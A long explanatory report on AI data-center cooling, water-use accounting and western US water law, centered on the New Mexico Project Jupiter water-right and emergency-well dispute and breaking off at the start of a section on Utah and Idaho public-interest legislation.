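# How water rights shape where large AI clusters are built and which governments can oversee them

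## How AI clusters use water and how the law allocates it

An AI cluster is a large group of AI chips at one site, networked to train or run models together. The chips turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, which the cooling system must remove as fast as they produce it. Evaporating water is a cheap way to do this, so a big data center can need as much water as a town. Others often already have a claim to that water. In the United States, state law determines who may take water from a river or an aquifer and who has to stop in a dry year. Congress has generally left these decisions to the states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026). Much of this law developed when the competing users were farms, mines and mills.

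A cluster's location also largely determines which governments can inspect it, tax it, set conditions on it or order it to stop. If scarce water pushes clusters from one state or country to another, it may therefore change who can oversee the AI that companies develop in them. How often that happens depends partly on engineering, because water law has little effect on operators who need little water.

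### How the heat gets out

*Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) traces the heat through three loops of fluid. The first loop picks up heat from the chips. In older data centers its fluid is air, which fans blow through the racks. AI chips pack so much power into a rack that operators increasingly run liquid through metal plates attached to the chips, but air still has to remove about a fifth or more of the heat in such racks (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*). A heat exchanger then moves the heat into a second loop, which serves the whole building. Many operators chill this loop with large refrigeration machines. The third loop, which uses most of a large site's water, runs outdoors and releases the heat, nearly always into the air.

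In evaporative cooling, the outdoor equipment is typically a cooling tower. Warm water sprays down through the tower while air moves up through it. Some of the water evaporates, which cools the rest, and the cooled water recirculates. Evaporating a liter absorbs roughly two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, so a tower that shed all its heat this way would lose about 1.5 liters per kilowatt-hour. Minerals stay behind and build up, so the operator must regularly drain some of the water and add fresh water.

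Dry cooling does not evaporate water. Fans push outside air over a radiator, and the coolant stays inside its pipes. Hot weather limits this method because a radiator can only cool the fluid to a few degrees above the outside air temperature. In Masanet's example, chips accept coolant at 45°C. With a 5-degree margin, dry coolers can serve them until the outside air reaches 40°C, which seldom happens in most climates. Servers that need colder coolant reach the limit in much cooler weather, and then refrigeration machines have to run. Nvidia has announced that its newest AI hardware, the Rubin generation, can take liquid at up to 45°C (113°F), according to *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble*, a 2026 paper from ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington.

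Dry cooling saves water but usually uses more electricity, and estimates of how much more vary considerably. In company disclosures that Han and colleagues collected, water-cooled data centers use 25 to 35 percent less electricity than air-cooled ones. The gap is smaller between two sites that one company runs in Nevada. Over a year, the ratio of total electricity to computing electricity was 6.4 to 10.2 percent higher at the mostly dry site than at the evaporative one. Season probably explains much of the difference between these estimates, since at least one of the disclosures refers to peak summer demand and the Nevada figures are annual averages. The annual figure is the better guide to the power bill, but the summer figure may matter more to a developer with a fixed grid connection, because on the hottest afternoons fans and compressors use power that could otherwise run chips.

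Data centers with closed-loop cooling can still consume water through evaporation. The same liquid circulates past the chips, but its heat still has to leave the building, and the operator may well use evaporation to release it. Outdoor cooling equipment can evaporate water even when the coolant stays sealed inside it. Masanet describes cooling towers that spray water on the outside of a sealed coolant pipe, and dry coolers that mist the incoming air on hot days. Han and colleagues describe a campus under construction in Indiana whose owner says its closed-loop system recirculates the same water. The owner has nevertheless secured 8 million gallons a day for evaporative cooling in the hottest weather. The campus may not be able to run at full capacity until that supply arrives, which the utility plans for 2031.

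Filling the loops also takes water, but very little. Masanet estimates that the chilled-water loop of a 100-megawatt data center takes roughly half a million to 1.5 million liters to fill, about what three to eight American homes use indoors in a year. A town therefore learns almost nothing about water use from a developer's promise of a closed loop until the developer also names the outdoor equipment and the demand on the hottest day.

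| Arrangement | Water use once the loops are full | Electricity for cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Air or liquid at the chips, cooling tower outdoors | High, and highest in hot weather | Low |
| Closed loop at the chips, dry coolers with a water spray on hot days | Low over the year, possibly high on peak days | Between the other two |
| Closed loop at the chips, dry coolers only | Near zero | Usually higher, but modest where chips accept warm coolant |

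### Counting the water

Water "use" can mean either withdrawal, which is all the water taken from a source, or consumption, which is the part that does not return to it. In *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?*, Cooley and Shimabuku (2026) compiled figures for large data centers around the world for the Pacific Institute, a water research group. Among the 36 sites with figures for both quantities, the typical one consumed 74 percent of what it withdrew, compared with an average of about 12 percent for public water supplies across the contiguous United States. Cooling towers evaporate most of their water, whereas households send most of theirs down the drain to treatment plants that can return it to the river.

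A data center's water consumption leaves less for downstream users. The utility that supplies the site is more concerned with withdrawal, especially on the day of highest demand, because its pumps and treatment plant must be large enough for that day. Cooley and Shimabuku, using data from Han and colleagues, report that peak demand at data centers is 3 to 30 times the daily average, compared with less than 3 times at hospitals. An operator can therefore accurately report a modest yearly total and still request more capacity than a small town has.

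There is also a difference between direct use, which happens at the site, and indirect use, which happens mainly at the power plants that supply it. The standard estimate of direct use is a single multiplication:

annual direct water use (liters) = IT electricity (kWh) × water usage effectiveness (liters per kWh)

IT electricity is the electricity that computing equipment uses, excluding fans, pumps and chillers. Water usage effectiveness is the number of liters of water a site uses per kilowatt-hour of IT electricity, so a lower figure is better, despite the name.

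A cluster whose computing equipment draws 1 gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. At 1.8 liters of water per kilowatt-hour, it needs about 15.8 billion liters a year. Western water law uses acre-feet, each about 1.233 million liters (325,851 gallons), so the cluster needs roughly 12,800 acre-feet a year. If an irrigated crop consumes 3 acre-feet per acre, a plausible figure for a dry climate, that is as much water as about 4,300 acres of farmland consume. At a near-zero rate of 0.01 liters per kilowatt-hour, the same cluster would need about 71 acre-feet, or as much as 24 acres.

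| Liters per kWh | Where the rate comes from | Liters a year for 1 GW | Acre-feet a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | AI data centers, in Cooley and Shimabuku | 15.8 billion | 12,800 |
| 0.36 | Modeled US average for 2023, in Cooley and Shimabuku | 3.2 billion | 2,600 |
| 0.06 | Lowest company average, in Han and colleagues | 526 million | 430 |
| 0.01 | Illustration of a nearly dry site | 88 million | 71 |

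The figure of 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour is reasonable for a cluster with cooling towers in a warm, dry place, but a poor estimate for AI clusters in general. Cooley and Shimabuku take it from a 2025 study of AI servers and say it is five times the national average because AI racks produce denser heat. That explanation is incomplete, since a kilowatt-hour produces the same amount of heat in a dense rack as in a sparse one, and water use depends mostly on the outdoor cooling equipment. The figure also exceeds every company average in Han and colleagues' table of twelve American operators, which range from 0.06 to 1.36, although those averages mix hot sites with cool ones. But *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) uses 1.8 to 3.0 liters for evaporative cooling in hot climates. Masanet found forecasts of the American average in 2030 as far apart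 as 0.22 and 2.5, with the low one assuming a broad shift to advanced liquid cooling.

Two adjustments help when comparing the result with a real project. First, announcements often give a campus's total power, including cooling. If the total is 1.2 times the computing load, a 1-gigawatt campus has about 833 megawatts of computing, and the estimate falls to about 10,700 acre-feet. Second, if the 1.8 liters measures consumption, and consumption is three-quarters of withdrawal, the site has to take in about 17,000 acre-feet to consume 12,800. In *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, Koomey (2026) compared the twenty largest operators and found that some report withdrawal, some report consumption, and seven publish no rate.

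Indirect water use is a cluster's total electricity use multiplied by the water the grid consumes per kilowatt-hour. *The Hidden Water Geography of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi and Dominici, 2026) uses 1.41 liters per kilowatt-hour as a benchmark for a relatively low-water American grid region. At that rate, the 1-gigawatt cluster, with total electricity use 1.2 times its computing load, would indirectly consume 14.8 billion liters, or 12,000 acre-feet, a year. The electricity for a cluster with dry cooling can therefore be associated with about as much evaporation as a cluster with evaporative cooling causes on site. This estimate is uncertain because a large part of it can be evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs that would exist anyway. Excluding that evaporation cuts the paper's national figure for indirect use by 43 percent. For a cluster powered by wind and solar, indirect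 use is close to zero.

Guidi and Dominici assign responsibility for a cluster's cooling water to local water managers and permitting authorities, and for the water used to generate its electricity to utility planners and the commissions that regulate them. The cluster's water right covers only the water used at its site. The power plant may be in another river basin or state and have its own water right.

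### Who may take water

Most western states follow prior appropriation, the rule that whoever first put water to beneficial use has first claim to it in a shortage. According to the American Bar Association, gold miners developed the rule because they worked land they did not own and could not claim water as landowners. Courts and legislatures later confirmed the custom. A water right attaches to a particular use in a particular place, and its holder can sell it much like other property. In *Priority*, Hobbs (2002), then a Colorado Supreme Court justice, called priority the most misunderstood part of that property right.

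A water right requires beneficial use. The holder must use the water without waste for a purpose the state accepts, and the amount actually used sets the size of the right. Buying water just to hold it does not count, and in many states a right lapses after years without use. States have long accepted industrial uses, so cooling computers usually qualifies. Legislators in Idaho and Utah have taken up the newer question of whether a state should keep treating it like any other industrial use.

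Each right also has a priority date, usually the date its first holder began developing the use. Earlier rights are senior and later ones junior, and the date determines who gets water when there is too little for everyone (Ormerod 2020, *Western Water Law*). The size or value of the business does not matter, so a trillion-dollar company with a right from this year is junior to a bean farm with a right from 1880. In New Mexico, the senior holders are typically Native Americans, farmers and acequias (community irrigation ditches), while cities and industry are typically junior, according to the New Mexico Office of the State Engineer's *Active Water Resource Management (AWRM)*.

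Riparian rights, the basis of water law in most eastern states, come with owning land beside the water. The owner may make reasonable use of the water as long as it does not unreasonably harm downstream neighbors, regardless of who started using it first. In a drought, everyone is supposed to cut back. Many of these states now also require permits. The National Agricultural Law Center (2017) lists Virginia and Wisconsin among the states that require permits for both surface water and groundwater, and Tennessee and West Virginia as requiring only registration. A few states, including Washington, combine riparian rights with priority for earlier users.

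Groundwater law is less orderly. States have drawn on five doctrines, and few apply any of them uniformly, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's chart of high-capacity wells. Under the rule of capture, which Texas follows, landowners may generally pump the water beneath their land even if a neighbor's well goes dry, as long as they don't act maliciously or waste the water. The reasonable-use rule also requires the pumping to serve a reasonable purpose on the land above. Under correlative rights, landowners over an aquifer must share it. Wisconsin uses a rule from the Restatement of Torts, a legal treatise, that makes pumpers liable for certain unreasonable harms. Other states, such as Utah and Wyoming, apply priority dates to groundwater too and require a permit for the well. The law professor Gabriel Eckstein told the Texas Water Resources Institute that many states adopted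 the reasonable-use rule after disputes between neighbors, to respect property rights while placing some limit on them.

The same site can face different rules depending on where its water comes from. A Texas campus that takes river water ranks among other users by the date of its right, but if it uses a well it has far more freedom, subject to any local groundwater district's requirements. Arizona limits and measures groundwater pumping in some areas and regulates it much less in others.

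### Getting water where others already hold the rights

In a fully allocated basin, existing rights already cover all the water that the river or aquifer reliably yields. A newcomer can apply for a right from the state engineer, the official who administers water rights in several western states, including New Mexico and Utah, but the application may fail because no unclaimed water is left. If it succeeds, the new right is junior to every other right on the stream, which makes it an unreliable supply for a data center that runs around the clock and needs the most water in the hottest weeks. Gravel2Gavel's *Structuring Water Resilience for Data Center Development*, a 2026 article by lawyers at the firm Pillsbury, reports that lenders and investors scrutinize data centers with junior rights for this reason.

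One alternative is to buy an old right, usually from a farm. The sale alone does not let the buyer use the water for cooling. The buyer must file a change application, a request to move the right to a new use, place or well without losing its priority date. Other users on the stream can object, and the state engineer or, in Colorado, a water court then examines whether the move would injure them. Penn State's course page *Doctrine of Prior Appropriation* traces the principle to the gold rush, when holders could sell or transfer their rights so long as they did not interfere with those of others. Some states add a public-interest test, which lets the agency refuse a change or attach conditions to it because of its effect on the public.

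The difference between withdrawal and consumption also affects how much water a buyer gets when purchasing a right. Suppose a farm diverts 1,000 acre-feet a year, its crops consume 600, and 400 drain back to the river, where a neighbor downstream depends on them. If the buyer evaporated all 1,000, the neighbor would lose water they have a right to. Agencies therefore commonly let the buyer consume only the 600 that the farm consumed. The 1-gigawatt cluster would need more than twenty such farms at 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour, but only about an eighth of one at 0.01 liters. This difference largely explains why developers facing a difficult change application reconsider their cooling design.

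The more common alternative is to buy water from a city. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that public water systems supply about 97 percent of the water that American data centers use on site. One reason, according to the service, is that a connection may take less time and fewer steps than a permit for a well or river intake. Another is that the water arrives clean enough for the equipment. The data center has only a contract with the city, which holds the water right. Often the city holds several rights with different dates, backed by some reservoir storage.

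That arrangement takes much of the decision away from the state. If the city already has enough water under its existing rights, the state engineer may have no new application to rule on, and the choice falls to a city council or utility board. In *Thirst for Data* (2026), a study from the University of Colorado's law school, Anderson and Stellato identify this as a limit on controlling data centers through reviews of new and transferred rights. Aurora Water, a large supplier near Denver, refuses to deliver water to the least efficient large users, though in its guide it also invites those developers to discuss measures that would make their projects acceptable. A city can also have a legal right to water but lack the pipes or treatment capacity to deliver it. Han and colleagues quote a water authority representative in Newton County, Georgia, who answered a data center's request for 6 million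 gallons a day by saying, "we just don't have the water."

### Three ways a supply can stop

Curtailment is a legal order or rule that reduces or stops water use during a shortage. It can affect a cluster through three separate routes, which people often conflate.

A user with an older, or senior, right who is not getting the full amount can make a call, which asks the state to enforce rights in order of date. Officials then shut off upstream users with newer, or junior, rights until the water arrives. Aspen Journalism's *White River call significant for water users* describes a call in western Colorado, where a local water district sought the 620 cubic feet per second that its hydroelectric plant at Taylor Draw Dam had a right to. It was only the second call ever on that river, which shows that a junior right can look safe for decades. Officials may also let a junior user keep taking water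 if it would never reach the senior user, for instance because it would sink into a dry riverbed on the way.

Users who depend on a shared reservoir are instead cut back as its storage falls, by amounts that rules or contracts fix in advance, without anyone having to complain first. The Colorado River's shortage rules are the largest example. The Sopris Sun reported on a smaller one, an account in Colorado's Green Mountain Reservoir that replaces water for users whose own rights are too junior to keep diverting during a downstream call. In one dry year the account ran short from mid-August. Officials kept what remained for the most senior beneficiaries, while an emergency plan let some towns keep diverting by using water from other reservoirs. Irrigators without such a plan had to stop.

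A city's drought plan can restrict customers to make stored water last, even when the city holds valid rights to all the water it needs. California requires every urban supplier to adopt a plan for shortages, and a bill pending in June 2026 would make suppliers count data centers' demand in their yearly assessments, according to Anderson and Stellato. For a large customer, the contract may matter more than the general plan. Pillsbury's lawyers report that utilities and developers now routinely negotiate who gets priority and when a drought declaration allows the utility to interrupt supply. A data center with a weak contract can lose water even in a year when no senior user has called for water and no reservoir rule applies.

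Suppose three users on a small stream each hold a right to 40 units of water a year, or 120 units in total. The farm's right dates from 1890, the city's from 1950 and the cluster's from 2026. Each user consumes everything it takes, so nothing flows back for the next. Here is how the water divides by priority and by equal sharing, a rough stand-in for the riparian rule, in a year that yields 100 units and in a drought year that yields 60.

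| Year and rule | Farm (1890) | City (1950) | Cluster (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units, by priority | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| 60 units, by priority | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| 100 units, shared equally | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 60 units, shared equally | 20 | 20 | 20 |

When the stream carries half the water that the three rights add up to, the cluster gets none under prior appropriation and half its water under equal sharing. If the company had bought the farm's right and used a change application to move it to the cluster with its 1890 priority date, the cluster would receive 40 units in both years, the farm would receive none in either, and the city would still drop to 20 in the drought. If the cluster were instead a customer of the city, its supply in the drought would come out of the city's 20 units, and the drought plan and the contract would determine how the shortage was divided between the cluster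 and the city's other customers. The cluster's supply in the drought could therefore range from full to none, depending on the water right or contract the company obtained years earlier.

A cluster with both cooling towers and enough dry coolers can keep running through a year when it receives zero units of water, if the grid can supply the extra electricity on hot days. Without the dry coolers, it has to reduce computing or bring in water from elsewhere.

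A company that expects a zero in the last column can look for a site with better access to water, pay for an older water right, sign a contract with a city or spend more on dry cooling. Only the first option moves the cluster. Lawsuits, permit hearings and refusals from New Mexico to Chile offer evidence on whether water law has changed where companies build or mainly how they cool what they build. If a cluster does move, that may also change which governments can oversee the AI inside it and how much power they have to do so.

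## New Mexico: a farm's water right and Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter is an AI cluster under construction at Santa Teresa, in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, two miles north of the Mexican border. Oracle and OpenAI will be its tenants. According to Michigan Public's *Worries over water as a giant data center*, an NPR report from June 2026, the campus covers 1,400 acres, will generate about 2.5 gigawatts of its own electricity and could cost $165 billion. An Oracle official told NPR that the company expected to turn on the computers by the end of the year.

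The site is in the Chihuahuan Desert, near a stretch of the lower Rio Grande that is dry sand for most of the year. A water engineer at New Mexico State University told NPR that groundwater levels are falling by one or two feet a year or more. The developers contracted to buy water from Santa Teresa Capital, a company that owns a nearby sod farm and holds a water right dating from 1971, rather than ask the state for a new right to pump groundwater. NPR reported that the project had purchased the right, but Oracle describes buying water from an existing right holder, and Santa Teresa Capital was still acting as the owner when it applied for a new well in October 2025.

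### What the farm's right allows

In its application, Santa Teresa Capital described the right, state file number LRG-3150-E, as a right to pump 2,400 acre-feet a year for irrigation, municipal, industrial, commercial and recreational use within about 32,000 acres. Online state records that the journalist Heath Haussamen consulted instead list 2,500 acre-feet for commercial purposes. In practice, the company had used the water to grow turf.

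The legal dispute is over whether that list or the farm's past use defines the right. If the list does, the owner could already sell water to a construction site. If past use does, the sale changes the purpose from irrigation to industry, and the state engineer must notify the public and give people a chance to object before allowing it.

The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group based in Tucson, makes the argument for past use in its *Emergency Verified Petition for Writ of Mandamus and Request for Stay* (2026). It quotes Elizabeth Anderson, the state engineer, who told NPR that the developers were "just taking a water right that exists" and "using it for something else." Anderson meant this as reassurance, and she said that no new right was being created and that the project would not take water away from farmers. The Center treats the remark as an admission that the use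 had changed.

The Center's argument is weakest on the list of uses. The Center does not explain in its petition why the owner of a right that already covers industrial use must change the right's purpose before supplying an industrial customer, and it repeated the full list in its own earlier protest. But the list may not be conclusive. It comes from "amended declarations," filings in which an owner describes a right, and under western water law actual beneficial use normally sets a right's size. The word "commercial" settles little, because Gilbert Mesa, the company's agent, also applied it to the turf business, saying the wells had served "commercial purposes to irrigate a commercial sod farm."

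The amount is also in dispute. The Center compiled the farm's meter readings and found that the farm had never pumped 2,400 acre-feet in a year. Its highest total was 2,089, in 2019, and its average over the latest five years was 1,222. Selling the unused part of the right would therefore increase pumping, even though the total would stay within the right's limit.

### How much water the campus needs

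During the county's review in autumn 2025, the developers said that operations would use an average of 20,000 gallons of water a day, with a peak of 60,000. County commissioners voted on September 19 for a deal that included this limit and a 30-year exemption from property tax. The final contract, which the commission's chairman signed weeks later, limited only "potable" water. Haussamen found that the word was missing from the version the commissioners had approved. Two commissioners, including the chairman, insisted in December that the limit covered the whole campus and its power plants.

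In April 2026, the state engineer's office said that the project needed almost a million gallons a day, or about 1,100 acre-feet a year. That was about fifty times the county's figure. The office's number came only from an informal conversation in February, when a lawyer for the project mentioned it to Nat Chakeres, the office's general counsel. The office had neither asked for documents nor received any. Oracle did not give Haussamen its own figure, but it confirmed that the campus power plants would use water from the farm. The developers had not told the public this during the county's review.

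The developers originally planned to run gas turbines on the campus, using water from the same farm that supplied the construction site. Oracle said in April that it needed the water partly for equipment that controls the turbines' emissions. By June it had replaced the turbines in its plans with fuel cells, which produce electricity from gas without burning it.

Oracle published new figures in August. Pitcock (2026), in *Project Jupiter’s Water Use*, put the initial fill at about 11 million gallons, mostly for the closed cooling loops of the four data center buildings. After that, the cooling system and fuel cells would together need about 168,000 gallons a year (roughly half an acre-foot), nearly all of it for the fuel cells.

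| Date and origin of the figure | Amount | In acre-feet | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025, developers | 20,000 gallons a day on average | 22 a year | Daily operations; in the final contract, drinking water only |
| April 2026, state engineer's office | Almost 1 million gallons a day | About 1,100 a year | The project's needs with gas turbines |
| August 2026, Oracle | About 11 million gallons once, then 168,000 a year | 34 once, then 0.5 a year | Cooling and fuel cells |
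| April 14 to July 31, 2026, meter on the new well | About 104 million gallons | 318 | Construction, and possibly some turf |

The developers had planned closed-loop cooling from the start, so the drop from 1,100 acre-feet to half an acre-foot probably came almost entirely from the change of power plant. No water agency ordered that change, which NPR says came after the press had reported the million-gallon figure. Public anger over water may have contributed, and so may air pollution, since the turbines' permit applications allowed for up to 13 million tons of greenhouse gases a year.

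Oracle's figure for the initial fill is plausible. It equals about 9.5 million liters per building, near the top of Masanet's estimated range for a building with a quarter of the campus's power. Pitcock states that day-to-day cooling needs no added water, which is consistent with dry coolers, but does not name the outdoor equipment. The comparison with nine households' use leaves out kitchens and restrooms. At the full 20,000 gallons a day in the county contract, these would use more than forty times as much water as the cooling system and fuel cells.

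The farm's right allows 2,400 acre-feet a year, too little for evaporative cooling at this scale. If the campus's total power is 1.2 times its computing load, cooling towers would need about 27,000 acre-feet a year at 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour, or 5,400 at the modeled American average of 0.36. For comparison, *Data Centers and Water Use* (Chakeres, 2026), a presentation to state legislators, reports that Meta's data center near Los Lunas uses an average of 213 acre-feet a year, mainly for cooling.

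None of Oracle's August figures include construction, which has used far more water. The new well that the state engineer authorized pumped about 104 million gallons in its first three and a half metered months. That is more than nine times the initial fill, and enough to supply the finished cooling system and fuel cells for about 600 years at Oracle's rate. The Center attributes the pumping to Project Jupiter, but the meter readings can't confirm this because Santa Teresa Capital had asked for the well to serve both the turf and the construction site.

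### An emergency well in two days

A right holder who applies to move a well or change the use of its water in New Mexico must show that the change will not impair other water rights, work against water conservation in the state or harm the state's public welfare. After public notice, other right holders can protest, as can people without water rights whom the change would affect "substantially and specifically." The state engineer can then deny the application or hold a hearing, with evidence and cross-examination, before acting on it.

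A 1959 statute makes an exception for failed wells, letting the owner drill a replacement within 100 feet of the old well and use it immediately, with public notice and a hearing to follow. The new well must tap the same underground source and take the same amount as the right allowed from the old one. The exception applies only in an emergency, when waiting for notice and a hearing would cause "crop loss or other serious economic loss."

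Santa Teresa Capital applied under this exception on October 21, 2025. Mesa wrote that one well had stopped working after its screen and casing failed, and that two more were beyond repair. Two working wells were already supplying both the turf and "a large-scale industrial project," and could not produce enough for both. Mesa argued that without a replacement, the region's only commercial sod farm would lose production, which would hurt the parks, sports fields and golf courses that depended on it, and that delays would cost the industrial project money. The application's coordinates put the new well about 50 feet from the old one.

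Anderson's office approved the request on October 23. It found that the new well would affect the Rio Grande and neighboring wells no more than the old one had. It required a meter and monthly pumping records, ordered the company to plug the old well, and limited the water to the amount, place and purpose that the right already allowed. The authorization did not commit the office to approving the permanent application and would expire once the state engineer ruled on it.

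The finding about the old well's effects is hard to reconcile with the later pumping. According to the Center, the old well had averaged 117 acre-feet a year over the previous decade, and the new one pumped 318 acre-feet in less than four months. Anderson's office could answer that the effect on the river depends mainly on total pumping from all the farm's wells, which might still be within past levels if the other wells pumped less.

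Santa Teresa Capital published its notice on November 21. By early January, the Center and about thirty other people and businesses had protested. In April, the office told the parties that it would send the matter to its hearing unit. The new well began pumping that month, and by late August the office still had not scheduled a hearing.

### The stay and the ruling

On August 20, 2026, the Center asked the New Mexico Supreme Court for a writ of mandamus, an order that makes an official carry out a legal duty. It argued that the emergency exception covers a change in a well's location but not a change in the water's use, and that a delay for a new customer is not the kind of loss lawmakers had in mind. In 1959, the state's attorney general recommended emergency legislation because a farmer whose well failed in the growing season would lose the crop before the notice period ended. The Center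 said it would not have objected to an emergency well for the turf alone.

Anderson has good answers to parts of this. The statute covers "other serious economic loss" as well as crop loss and does not restrict the exception to farms. Wells had failed, and the turf business was an existing use that stood to suffer. If the right already included industrial use, the only change before her office was the 50-foot move, which is the kind of change the exception is meant for. In the August presentation, Chakeres also told legislators that the project's water use was "based on an existing water right." But the Center has the stronger argument on the wording of the emergency, because the statute refers to delay that "would" cause "serious" loss, whereas the office found only that delay "may result in economic loss."

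Oracle said in April that the farm's combined pumping, including the water for Project Jupiter, remained below historical levels, so the project was reallocating water without adding demand. That would be true only if the farm cut back its own pumping. The farm has recently averaged 1,222 acre-feet a year, and the turbines would have needed another 1,100. The total of about 2,320 would have been within the water right but higher than the meter has recorded in any year. With fuel cells instead of turbines, the claim is much more plausible for the finished campus. Oracle also cites the project's $50 million commitment to local water and wastewater systems and an irrigation program that it expects to save 21 million gallons a year. Those savings would far exceed the finished campus's use of farm water, but they are only about a fifth of what the new well had pumped by the end of July.

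Within three days of the petition, all five justices agreed to suspend the authorization while they considered the case, in the New Mexico Supreme Court's *Order* (2026) of August 23. The order covered construction water from the new well. It did not halt construction or suspend every other water approval, as Willis (2026) pointed out in *New Mexico Supreme Court puts Project Jupiter air proceeding, emergency well authorization*. The Center for Biological Diversity's *New Mexico Supreme Court Pauses Illegal Water Use for Project Jupiter Construction* (2026) overstated the order's scope by saying that all water use at the site had to stop immediately. A separate order paused hearings on the air permit for the fuel cells.

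The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, then took the challengers' side against another part of the state government. *New Mexico DOJ files support for Project Jupiter permit petitions* (Lopez, 2026) reports that his department told the court that the exception protects only existing uses and that Anderson could not approve the request without notice and a hearing. According to Torrez, Anderson's office had also ignored its own guidance on emergencies and earlier decisions that rejected similar claims of economic loss. If he is right, the office treated this applicant more leniently than others, which would be a serious objection no matter how little water the finished campus used.

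On September 17, the court unanimously rejected both the water and air challenges, according to KUNM's *FRI* (2026). *Water can flow again for construction of massive Project Jupiter data center* (Kinsey, 2026) reported that the ruling restored access to groundwater for construction. The vote alone does not establish that the authorization was lawful. Mandamus is an unusual remedy that, by the Center's own account, requires a purely legal question, virtually undisputed facts and an urgent need that no other proceeding can meet. A court can refuse it because one of these is missing, and the parties disagreed even about whether the use had changed.

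The Center then filed an ordinary lawsuit against the state engineer's office in Santa Fe County District Court on November 19, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges New Mexico’s OK of Water for Project Jupiter Construction* (2026). The Center again claims that the office denied the public due process, and adds that the office violated its duty to ensure that the public's water goes to beneficial use. The Center wants water use at the construction site to stop until the state has met every legal requirement, including the hearing.

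### The Rio Grande settlement

New Mexico also has to reduce groundwater pumping in this basin because of an agreement with Texas. The Rio Grande Compact of 1938 divides the river among Colorado, New Mexico and Texas. The aquifers beside the river are connected to it, so pumping in New Mexico reduces the flow that reaches Texas. Texas sued over this in 2013, and the federal government joined the case with similar claims. The US Supreme Court rejected an earlier settlement among the three states because it would have ended the federal government's claims without its consent. The court approved a revised settlement on May 26, 2026, according to the newsletter Western States Water (2026).

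Under the groundwater part of the settlement, New Mexico must cut the basin's water consumption by 18,200 acre-feet a year within ten years, and by at least half of that within five. It must do so by acquiring and permanently retiring groundwater rights. Each acre of farmland that depends only on groundwater counts as 2.6 acre-feet toward the cut, and each acre that also has river water counts as 1.97. If the state bought out only farms with both, it would have to stop groundwater use on about 9,240 acres. Within two years, it must also adopt a management plan that includes closing the basin and limiting the effect of household wells.

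At 2.6 acre-feet an acre, the 1,100 acre-feet for the turbines would have cancelled out the water saved by retiring more than 420 acres of farmland, if the campus had consumed all of it and the farm had not cut its own use. Oracle's later figure for yearly operation equals the water saved by retiring about a fifth of an acre. State Representative Micaela Lara Cadena was referring to demand on the larger scale when she told NPR that officials were working out how to retire farmland and were then "putting water to a new use."

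The settlement limits total consumption and does not prohibit a particular owner from selling water to a data center. Closing the basin to new rights would make old ones like the sod farm's more valuable to newcomers. It would also make the hearing more important, because Anderson's office treats compliance with interstate compacts as a core part of the public welfare. Chakeres said in October 2025 testimony, which the Center for Biological Diversity attached to its petition, that the office had recently denied another company's application partly for that reason. Chakeres called the public welfare test a "one-way ratchet" because harm can defeat an application but a benefit cannot rescue one that fails on other grounds. Mesa's point that the state regarded the project as a priority would therefore carry little weight at a hearing.

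The Center would need such a hearing to use the settlement against the well. The only outsider that can enforce the groundwater agreement is an irrigation district, which can sue over the required cut. At a hearing, opponents could argue that pumping above the recent average would increase the river's losses while the state is paying to reduce them. They could also ask how much of the water each use consumes. Some irrigation water soaks back into the ground, but water sprayed to control dust mostly evaporates, so pumping the same volume for dust control could take more from the river.

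The sod farm's junior water right is another risk for the project. Farmers in the Elephant Butte Irrigation District have rights with a 1903 priority date, according to the Center's protest, and the farm's right dates from 1971. If the state enforced priority in a severe shortage, the farm's wells would be among the first it shut off, along with those of several towns.

### What the state engineer could stop

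Anderson could have refused the emergency request in October 2025. Santa Teresa Capital would then have had to wait for notice, protests and a hearing while two working wells supplied both the turf and the construction site. The delay would probably have slowed construction, reduced the turf harvest or led the developers to look for another seller. It would not have stopped the project, because the state engineer has authority over wells and water use but not over the buildings or the AI models that companies train in them. The Supreme Court's stay was similarly limited in reach and lasted 25 days.

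Her office can still deny the permanent application, which would end the authorization for the new well. But a denial will have less practical effect with each month of construction, because most of the disputed water will already be gone. The office also has limited information about who receives the water. The company must report pumping from all the wells under the right, but the office told Haussamen that it had no copy of the contract between the farm and the developers.

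The county had different leverage, the tax exemption, and commissioners could have insisted on a limit for all water, potable or not, in return for it. Lara Cadena recalled the developers telling commissioners that they would go elsewhere without a yes vote that day. Haussamen reported that the commissioners might now have to sue to undo the tax deal, which could also void the limit on drinking water.

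If Oracle's figures are right, a water agency will have very little water to withhold once the campus is running. New Mexico's application form has a category for temporary changes of up to 3 acre-feet a year, about six times what the cooling system and fuel cells would need. If the state shut off the farm's 1971 right in a drought, Oracle would have to replace about 457 gallons a day, or roughly one tanker truckload a week.

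## Utah and Idaho: changing the public-interest test

Opponents of New Mexico's Project Jupiter spent much of 2026 trying to get a hearing before the state engineer. Lawmakers in Utah and Idaho changed what water officials may consider in such cases. Utah's House Bill 60, which the governor signed on March 23, limits which public harms officials can cite to reject any water application. Idaho's House Bill 895, signed on April 2, applies only to data centers and declares that their water use conflicts with the public interest.

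Western water officials mostly check whether a new use would hurt people who already hold rights. A public-interest test also considers everyone else. In Utah, a plan must not "prove detrimental to the public welfare." The law professor Brig Daniels told Knox (2026), in *Data center*, that even before statehood, Mormon church courts tended to consider how water projects affected the community. In 1943, the Utah Supreme Court held that the state engineer must reject some applications on public-welfare grounds even when a stream has unclaimed water.

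### Bar H Ranch's first application

The Stratos project is a proposed data center campus with its own gas-fired power plant in Box Elder County's Hansel Valley, just north of the Great Salt Lake. The project is led by O'Leary Digital, a company co-founded by the television investor Kevin O'Leary. Utah Business (2026) lists AI first among the planned uses, but in July critics were still asking which company would occupy the campus.

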